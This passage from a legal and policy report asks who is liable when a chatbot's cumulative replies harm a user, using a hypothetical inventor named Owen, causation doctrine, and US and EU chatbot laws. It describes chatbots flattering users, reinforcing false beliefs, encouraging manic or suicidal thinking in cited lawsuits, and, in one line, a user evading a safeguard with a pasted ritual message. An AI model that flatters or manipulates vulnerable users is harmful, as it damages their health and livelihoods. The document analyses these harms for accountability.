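Even if the jury decides that the company was careless to launch its chatbot without a check on whole conversations, Owen still has to prove that this carelessness caused his harm. Courts normally use the but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. To apply the test, according to *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009), the court identifies the injury and the careless conduct, imagines the same events with the conduct corrected just enough to be careful, and decides whether the plaintiff would probably have escaped the injury, meaning a chance above 50%.

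This test works well for a single event. A speeding driver who hits a pedestrian isn't liable if he couldn't have stopped in time even at a safe speed. The test works badly when many small contributions add up to harm.

### Twenty-six mills

A landowner on a creek in New York sued 26 mill owners upstream over the stench from their waste, but conceded that the damage each one did was "merely nominal". Suppose that each mill discharges one unit of waste a day and that the creek starts to stink at 20 units. If any one mill closes, 25 units remain and the creek still stinks. Under the but-for test, therefore, none of the mills caused the stench. No single reply to Owen passes the test either if he got 40 and 38 would have been enough to make him resign.

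In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), Justice Kellogg let the landowner sue all the mills together. No single mill caused the injury, he wrote, but "all of the defendants did cause it". Each owner knew that the others were draining into the creek and what their combined waste did to it, so a court could treat them as if they had acted together. A federal court in California had allowed a similar joint suit in *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co.* (1883), against mines whose waste had mingled in one river.

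Kellogg's solution had limits. The landowner mainly wanted an order to stop the pollution, and Kellogg thought each mill would owe damages only for its own part. His reasoning also relied on what the mill owners knew, so it would be hard to apply to companies that didn't know other companies' chatbots were also encouraging Owen.

### Sufficient sets and material contributions

Later courts and scholars tried to repair the but-for test itself. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a railway's fire merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have burned the property, neither passes the test, because the damage would have happened without it. Under section 27 of the *Restatement (Third)*, each act counts as a cause if it would have caused the harm alone.

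A comment on section 27 extends the rule to cases like the creek, where no mill could have done the damage alone. An act can count as a cause if it is necessary to some group of acts that is large enough to do the harm. The first mill and any 19 others discharge 20 units, which is enough to spoil the creek, and without the first mill that group would fall short. The first mill is therefore a cause, and so is every other mill. Legal theorists call a similar idea the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". By this test, all forty encouraging replies to Owen are causes of his resignation.

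Robertson thinks the rule covers too much. In his example, eight people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Any three of the others supply 99%, and Harriet's 1% brings the total to 100%, so she counts as a cause, though hardly anyone would blame her. The drafters handle this with a separate rule that excuses trivial contributions. That rule would probably excuse the chatbot's remark on day 2 that a written log is a good habit.

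In Britain, the leading case is *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956). John Wardlaw spent eight years in a Scottish steel foundry and developed a lung disease from silica dust. Much of the dust came from hammers, and the employer wasn't at fault for that because nobody knew how to prevent it. The rest came from grinders whose dust extractors the employer had failed to maintain. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the grinder dust had made a "material", or more than trivial, contribution to the disease.

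Wardlaw's case is a good model for a mixed case, because one defendant produced both the dust it was at fault for and the dust it wasn't. If the chatbot had told Owen to stop taking his lithium, his family could argue that this message contributed materially to a breakdown that four weeks of acceptable replies had also helped to cause. In a pure case, however, every reply is acceptable and none corresponds to the grinder dust, so the family would have to find the fault in the company's design or monitoring.

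California's test for causation is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a jury had found the defendants negligent but not a cause of a 12-year-old boy's drowning. The California Supreme Court rejected the old but-for instruction because it confused jurors. The current instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as something a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and requires it to be more than "remote or trivial".

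This test is usually harder to satisfy than it sounds. The instruction has an optional last sentence that brings back the but-for test, and judges omit it mainly when each of several independent causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In a 2017 case about cigarettes, an appeals court extended that exception to causes that are sufficient only in combination. Other states are stricter. Massachusetts's highest court returned to the but-for test for most cases in 2021 (Garmisa, 2021).

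### One defendant, one conversation

Each mill owner could blame the others, but the company behind Owen's chatbot produced every reply itself. A court can therefore treat the whole conversation as one cause, and the but-for test works again. Without the forty replies, Owen might well have kept his job.

But that comparison favors Owen too much. The court has to imagine correcting only the careless conduct, and a careful company would still have offered him a chatbot, probably an encouraging one. He has to show that he would have kept his job if that chatbot had also suggested a second meter. In *Soule*, the California case about a car's design, the court held that a defect isn't a cause if the crash would have broken the driver's ankles anyway. The chatbot company could likewise argue that Owen ignored his wife and would have ignored the chatbot's suggestion too.

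The social media verdict in Los Angeles suggests that a jury can decide causation in such cases. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that jurors were told to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen and consider how the platforms worked. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Ten of the twelve jurors still found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. They didn't have to decide which video had harmed her, or whether social media was the only cause.

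### Could it happen, and did it happen here?

In cases about toxic substances, courts often ask separately whether the substance can cause that kind of harm at all (general causation) and whether it caused this plaintiff's harm (specific causation). The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Torts* notes that the same problems arise with activities such as repetitive motion. A typist with a damaged wrist can't trace the injury to one keystroke, just as a chatbot user may be unable to trace harm to one message.

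Studies of groups can show whether chatbots can cause a kind of harm, and they sometimes help show whether a chatbot harmed a particular person (specific causation). Suppose that each year 10 in 100,000 people who don't use a chatbot have a breakdown, compared with 25 in 100,000 similar people who use one. If the chatbot caused the difference, it accounts for 15 of the 25 breakdowns, or 60%. If the rate among users were 15 in 100,000, it would account for only 5 of the 15, or a third. Courts have generally let a jury decide specific causation when exposure more than doubles the risk, because the exposure then accounts for more than half the cases.

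No study of chatbots has measured such a ratio for breakdowns. The Institute says most courts don't require one, partly because people may have to sue before anyone has done the research. An average could also hide the risk to heavy users. If chatbots multiplied the risk by ten for 2% of users and didn't affect the rest, the average risk would rise by only 18%.

Without such a study, Owen's lawyers could support general causation with experiments on flattery and belief, and with case reports in which symptoms followed heavy use and faded after it stopped. Their case would be stronger if experts could also explain how the harm develops, though the illness might still have begun before the heavy use.

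The best evidence of specific causation is usually the complete chat log, with dates and stored memories. Unlike quoted excerpts, it can show whether Owen or the chatbot first mentioned surplus energy, and whether his confidence rose before or after the chatbot's replies.

His medical history could support or undermine the same account. If he was already sleeping three hours a night before day 2, a manic episode may have driven the conversations. If he had no earlier symptoms and recovered after he stopped using the chatbot, that would help his case, though episodes also end on their own or with treatment. His wife might testify that he had dropped two earlier inventions as soon as someone found a fault in them. That would be unusually good evidence of what he would have done if the chatbot had suggested a second meter.

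### Replaying the conversation

An expert can test a chatbot in a way that would be impossible with a human adviser, by giving the same model the same conversation up to day 34 and having it write the next reply again. Since the output is partly random, one replay proves little. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and prompt, and chose open models so that the model would stay fixed. For ChatGPT, the expert would need OpenAI to supply the exact version Owen used, along with its standing instructions, settings and whatever was in its memory that day.

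If the model drafts the resignation letter without raising doubts in 950 of 1,000 replays, the reply was typical of the design. If it does so in only 3, Owen was very unlucky, though the company could still be responsible for a rare failure. The expert could then change one feature, such as the memory, and measure how often the reply changes.

Replay can't show how Owen would have responded to different replies. Once one reply changes, his later messages can't be used, because he wrote them in answer to the original conversation. A second model can generate Owen's messages from that point on, as in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, but Owen himself might have written something else.

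This gap can decide a case. Suppose replays show that a safer version would have suggested a second meter 80% of the time, and the jury thinks there was a 60% chance that Owen would have taken the advice. The chance that the safer version would have saved his job is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so he loses. With a second, independent opportunity at the same odds, the chance rises to 1 − 0.52², or 73%, and he wins. The two opportunities probably wouldn't be independent, since a man who ignores the first suggestion is more likely to ignore the next, so the true figure would be between 48% and 73%.

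### When the last act is the user's own

Even if the conversation was a but-for cause, the law may treat a later act as breaking the chain of causation. Under the traditional rule, suicide does so because it is a deliberate choice by the person who dies. Courts have made exceptions when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a hospital or jail may have, and when the defendant's wrong left the person unable to control the impulse.

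A California appeals court set out a version of the second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A negligent defendant can be liable for a suicide if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person understood the act and could have refrained. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, it is enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the defendant never wanted the person to die.

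Under this rule, the months before a death become important evidence because they may show how the user's mind changed. But a company could argue that the user's careful preparations were a sign of control. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the suicide, but this defence is weaker if the company's own filters score messages for self-harm, because it must then have foreseen that some users would be at risk.

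*Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts criminal case, shows that a court can find that words sent from a distance caused a suicide. Before Conrad Roy died in 2014, his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, then 17, sent him many messages encouraging him to kill himself. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

However, the judge didn't base the conviction on the accumulated messages. Roy had abandoned the attempt partway through, which the judge thought broke the link to what Carter had written earlier. The judge found that she caused his death by then telling him over the phone to go back and doing nothing to get help. The case is therefore a useful precedent when a long series of messages includes a terrible one near the end, but of little use when every message was acceptable on its own. Carter also knew what she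 was telling Roy to do, whereas nobody at a chatbot company chooses an individual reply. But a family bringing a civil case wouldn't have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, as the prosecution did.

Owen's resignation was his own act too. Courts are less likely to find that it broke the chain of causation if the company's conduct was careless because it risked prompting rash decisions like his.

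### Illness that was already there

A defendant who is liable for an injury must pay for all of it, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. If a careless driver gently bumps a man with brittle bones, the driver pays for every fracture, even though most people would only have been bruised. So if Owen had an undiagnosed tendency to mania, the company couldn't reduce his damages merely because the same replies would have left Maya unharmed. But Owen first has to prove that the company was careless and that its chatbot caused his breakdown.

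An existing illness can still greatly reduce what the company owes. If Owen would have had the same breakdown two years later anyway, the company owes him only for having it early. If he was already ill and the chatbot made him worse, it normally owes him only for the worsening. Sometimes nobody can separate the worsening from the original illness. In *Newbury v. Vogel* (1963), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that the defendant must then pay for all of the harm. Robertson calls the ruling a "sizeable leap", but a substantial number of courts have followed it.

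The illness and the chatbot may even each have been enough to cause the breakdown in the same week. Robertson describes a policeman who received two fatal gunshot wounds a split second apart, one through a supposedly bulletproof vest. The vest's maker argued that he would have died of the other wound anyway. A Florida appeals court rejected that argument, though the maker won on another ground.

The risk factors that OpenAI points to in Adam Raine's history don't defeat his parents' claim by themselves. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another condition was also a substantial factor in causing the harm. But the history may make it harder for his parents to show that he would otherwise have lived. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes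 a newer case where the same dispute is likely, because the plaintiff has bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking.

### Misuse and shared fault

In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI also attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "unauthorised", "unintended" and "unforeseeable" use of ChatGPT, according to TechSpot. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used it "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Futurism reports.

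The defence depends mainly on whether the misuse was "unforeseeable". In product cases, a manufacturer generally has to allow for misuse that it can foresee, and teenagers will predictably tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts whatever the terms of service say. The defence is stronger against an adult who deliberately works around a safeguard, like the user in Moore and colleagues' study who pasted a ritual message into each new chat.

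Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages through comparative fault, under which the jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility. Suppose Owen's losses come to $600,000, of which $100,000 would have happened anyway because of an earlier illness. The illness isn't anyone's fault, so the jury subtracts that amount first. It then divides the other $500,000 by fault. American states have different rules for negligence claims:

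| Owen's share of the fault | California | States that bar plaintiffs who are mostly at fault | The few states that bar plaintiffs with any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 30% | $350,000 | $350,000 | $0 |
| 55% | $225,000 | $0 | $0 |

The jury would have to consider carefully when Owen was at fault. By the fifth week, the replies were part of the reason he refused to listen to anyone, so blaming him fully for that refusal would reduce the damages the company owed because of harm it had itself caused.

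A child's share of the fault is usually smaller, because the jury compares the child with others of the same age and experience. When a patient dies by suicide in a hospital that had a duty to prevent it, many courts don't reduce the damages. Families suing chatbot companies would benefit from that exception only if they could prove a similar duty, which is much harder for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than for a hospital with a patient on its ward.

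## Which laws settle in advance who must answer?

A jury divides the fault between Owen and the company only after he has lost his job. Legislators can settle part of this beforehand by deciding which company must act, and when. The duty can concern a reply (no instructions for suicide), a feature (no romantic characters for children) or a pattern of use (a reminder after three hours of chatting).

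A pure case is a good test of what a law adds, because rules about single replies change nothing in it. In the pure version of Owen's story, he asks only factual questions and gets two hundred accurate answers, nearly all of which encourage the same false belief. Owen is an adult who knows he is using a chatbot, and he never mentions suicide.

### Four laws on companion chatbots

The chatbot laws in New York, California, Washington and Oregon bind the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. A firm that only trained the model has no duties under them.

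| Law | In force | Duties toward all users | Extra duties toward minors | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Crisis protocol; notice at the start and every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | None | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Crisis protocol; notice if people could mistake the chatbot for a human | Break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual material | Injured people, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
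| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Crisis protocol; notice at the start and every three hours | Hourly notice; limits on sexual material; ban on manipulative techniques | Attorney general and injured people, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Crisis protocol with further steps if the user continues; notice if people could mistake the chatbot for a human | Break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual material, rewards and guilt | Injured people, on the same terms as in California |

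A crisis protocol is a procedure for recognising messages about suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a hotline. It would not apply to Owen in the pure case. New York and Washington would require the company to remind him that he was talking to a machine, which he knew, while California and Oregon would not require even that. No law in the table would have required the chatbot to mention a second meter.

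Even for users who do mention suicide, most of the duties apply to single messages. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many hotline referrals they issued, without any information about individual users. Such a report would not distinguish the hundred referrals that OpenAI counts in Adam Raine's case from one referral each for a hundred people.

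The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires more. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, operators must use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. To comply, an operator has to keep track of more than the latest message. This is the clearest duty in the four laws that is triggered by a pattern in what the user writes.

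### Which chatbots count

All of this assumes that Owen's chatbot is legally a companion, which may depend on a single word. California exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, and Oregon exempts software that operates "solely" for such purposes. ChatGPT would probably not qualify for either exemption, since many people also confide in it. The New York text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could claim this exemption much more plausibly.

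New York and Oregon also define a companion by three features, all of which it must have: it retains information from earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that only answers Owen's questions about patents lacks the second feature, so it is not a companion under either law. The companies know how much such wording matters, and McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they have sought rules that exempt some of their key products.

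### Washington's ban on manipulation

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) contains the most ambitious provision. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, or aims its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship. The bill's eight examples include praising users excessively, imitating a romantic partnership, making users feel guilty when they try to leave, encouraging them to keep secrets from parents, and promoting isolation from family or friends. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) warns companies that already comply with California's law that it has no such provision.

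A company can't easily tell from one reply whether praise is excessive. "That is an interesting result" is ordinary politeness on day 2, but forty such remarks in five weeks could be excessive. The ban therefore gives companies a strong reason to check whole conversations, at least with teenagers.

However, the ban covers only praise "designed" to foster attachment or prolong use. A company could say that it never designed its model to flatter anyone and that the flattery emerged from training on people's preferences. It could make the same argument under Oregon's rule, which restricts rewards and affirmations only when their purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise time. An attorney general could reply that a company which measures the flattery, sees that it keeps teenagers online and leaves it in place has made it part of the design. No court has chosen between these readings, since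 neither law is in force yet.

Owen is too old for either provision. If he were 15, the flattering replies in the original story might break Washington's rule, but the two hundred accurate answers probably wouldn't, because they contain no praise.

Enforcement also suits some harms better than others. Suppose a 15-year-old in California chats for four hours on each of 30 nights and never gets the reminder due after three hours. If the missing reminders injured the teenager and a court counts each one as a violation, the operator owes at least $30,000. A teenager who chats for twenty minutes a night is never due a reminder. In Washington, private plaintiffs can sue under the Consumer Protection Act only for injury to their business or property, so a family could not use it to recover damages for a death or a psychosis. Oregon relies on private suits alone, with no role for its attorney general,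 according to the law firm Miller Nash.

These laws don't replace the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. California's statute expressly adds its duties to those under other law, so a company can't defend itself against a lawsuit by a family like the Raines by showing that it sent every notice on time.

### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since 1 January 2026, limits what defendants can argue in lawsuits but creates no new duty. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers both the supplier that trained Owen's model and the deployer that built a chatbot around it, so neither can use that defense.

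They can still blame each other, because the section allows evidence about the fault of any other person or entity. It also allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. A company may not argue that the chatbot did it, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the chatbot would do. Andreas Matthias made a similar argument about learning machines. Baker Botts, a law firm, fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". In the pure case the prohibition would help Owen very little, because the company would rely on foreseeability anyway.

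### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require the companions to tell all users that they aren't human. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026. According to Roll Call, the committee first limited the age checks to companion chatbots and narrowed the crime to knowingly providing a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit behaviour or coerces them into suicide. The earlier version had covered even a risk of sexual conversations. The full Senate is not known to have voted on the bill.

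For an adult like Owen, the bill would only add a notice. If he were 15 and his chatbot counted as a companion, the bill would bar him from using it. That would prevent the harm, but it would also take the chatbot away from every teenager who uses it without trouble.

The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, fits cumulative harm better. It would class AI systems as products, so OpenAI could no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service. People could sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability. Deployers would be liable mainly if they modified or misused the system. According to the National Law Review, they could also ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent. The bill would cover harm from before its enactment, which raises questions of fairness. It would override state law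 only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

Under this bill, Owen could have sued over the pure case, but he would still have had to prove that the design was defective. The bill may not pass soon. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in committee, and if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

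### Attempts to override the states

Companies that operate nationally would prefer a single set of rules. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork would complicate compliance without protecting children. The four laws above only partly support this warning. A company can satisfy both the hourly and three-hourly reminder rules by sending a reminder every hour, but it can't easily reconcile different definitions of a companion.

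The federal government has so far tried to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly displace conflicting state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws. It has a good case on repeal, since an executive order can't erase a state statute, but the task force can still ask judges to strike one down.

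Congress has the power to override state laws. A House draft in June proposed overriding those on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general law, rules for deployers and protections for minors, which together cover most of what the four companion laws contain and the lawsuits rely on. But OpenAI is both a developer and a deployer, so it might argue that a rule about ChatGPT's training is a rule for developers.

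Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. That may be easier to pass starting in January, when Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

### Europe's new product directive

The European Union has done the most to decide who pays. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. A recital in the new directive's explanatory preamble treats a substantial update as a new release, so a 2025 chatbot could come under the new rules after a major change of model.

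The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It makes both the manufacturer and the maker of a defective component, such as the supplier of a model, liable without proof of carelessness. If both are liable, the victim can collect the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU is liable too.

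A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and the needs of the people it is meant for. A claim doesn't require any particular reply to be wrong, so in principle Owen could bring one over the pure case.

One obstacle is that the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held, under the old directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could compare its replies to that column. Owen would answer that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the software's function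 is to produce replies. His argument seems better, but it is weakest in the pure case, where he would be complaining about true information.

The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A diagnosed psychosis counts, but loneliness or dependence without a diagnosis probably doesn't. Purely financial loss doesn't count, so the order of events matters for Owen. If he resigned because he was already ill, his lost salary follows from the injury and the company owes it. If the chatbot only persuaded him to resign, and he fell ill later from worry about money, the company could argue that the salary wasn't part of the damage.

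The rules on evidence may be the most useful part for claims of cumulative harm. Once a claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. For Owen, that could include the company's tests of long conversations. American plaintiffs can already demand such documents, but in much of Europe this is a large change.

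The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to provide;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.

The court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

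In the pure case nothing obviously malfunctions, and there is little evidence so far of what damage a flattering chatbot typically causes. Owen would therefore depend on the rule about excessive difficulty. If replays of his conversation suggested a 70% chance that he would have stayed well with a safer chatbot, he could still lose without the presumption, because some European courts require near certainty before they treat a fact as proved. With the presumption, 70% might well be enough. A 48% chance would probably fail under either standard.

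The company also has a defence if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. OpenAI can't easily use it for products released after its August 2025 statement about long conversations.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply to developers and deployers. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act doesn't provide compensation for victims.

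Unlike most of the American rules, this one protects adults. The Act's recital on exploiting vulnerabilities also mentions harms that "may be accumulated over time", which is unusually close to the subject of this report. Whether the rule would have protected Owen depends on how the chatbot influenced him. The Act covers techniques that distort behaviour even if nobody intended that effect, but the technique itself must be deceptive or purposefully manipulative. Truthfully answering the questions he asks is neither. Holding back every fact against the motor might be deceptive, and if a regulator agreed, Owen could use the breach to support a presumption of defect under the product directive.

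The European Commission proposed a third European law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for carelessness. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system produced or failed to produce. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped Owen only in part, because he would still have had to prove that the output led to his breakdown. Without it, claims about carelessness depend on each country's ordinary law.

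### Insurance, a compensation fund or a safe harbour

Lawmakers could also require companies to buy insurance. The main advantage is that insurers have their own money at stake and can charge less to companies that monitor whole conversations. A family could also collect from the insurer if a small app company went bankrupt. For now, the law firm Baker Botts only advises companies to check whether their existing technology and cyber policies cover claims under the new chatbot laws.

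The main problem is that the losses would happen together. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict next year's total quite well. But a single update that slightly raised every user's risk, as in the earlier example, could cause 5,000 extra breakdowns at once. At $500,000 each, they would cost $2.5 billion. An insurer with no record of past losses would either charge a great deal to cover that risk or exclude it.

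A no-fault compensation fund is the only option here that would clearly suit the pure case, because Owen wouldn't have to find anything wrong with two hundred accurate answers. He would still have to show that the chatbot harmed him, and a fund becomes expensive if it can't tell who was harmed by the chatbot and who wasn't. Suppose 100 million users pay for the fund, and chatbots cause breakdowns in 1 in 100,000 of them each year. Paying those 1,000 people $500,000 each would cost $5 per user a year. But if another 10 in 100,000 would have had a breakdown anyway and the fund can't tell the two groups apart, it has to pay 11,000 people, at $55 per user.

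The American vaccine fund reduces this problem with an official table of injuries and time limits. If a listed injury follows a vaccine within the set time, the fund presumes that the vaccine caused it. Nobody could write such a table for chatbots yet. New Zealand's general no-fault accident scheme largely excludes mental injury unless it results from a physical injury, a sexual crime or a sudden traumatic event at work. Owen would probably receive no compensation under it.

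A safe harbour would protect a company from some or all liability if it monitors conversations to an agreed standard. The argument for it is that monitoring currently creates legal risk. A company that studies its long conversations will find users in trouble, and their lawyers can then show that the company knew. Online services had the same problem in 1995, when a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. A service that checked nothing had earlier escaped liability. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, so that companies could moderate without that risk.

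The history of Section 230 also gives a reason to oppose a safe harbour for chatbots. Courts came to read the law so broadly that it protected even services that did little moderation. A safe harbour for chatbots could fail similarly if it rewarded companies for having a monitor, whether or not the monitor worked. A company could run a cheap filter on every reply, catch nothing in a case like Owen's and still be immune. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting only companies that publish how many simulated users like Owen their monitors catch, and by shielding them from punitive damages but not from compensation. Companies would then have much less reason to avoid looking for harm, and Owen could still sue for what he lost.
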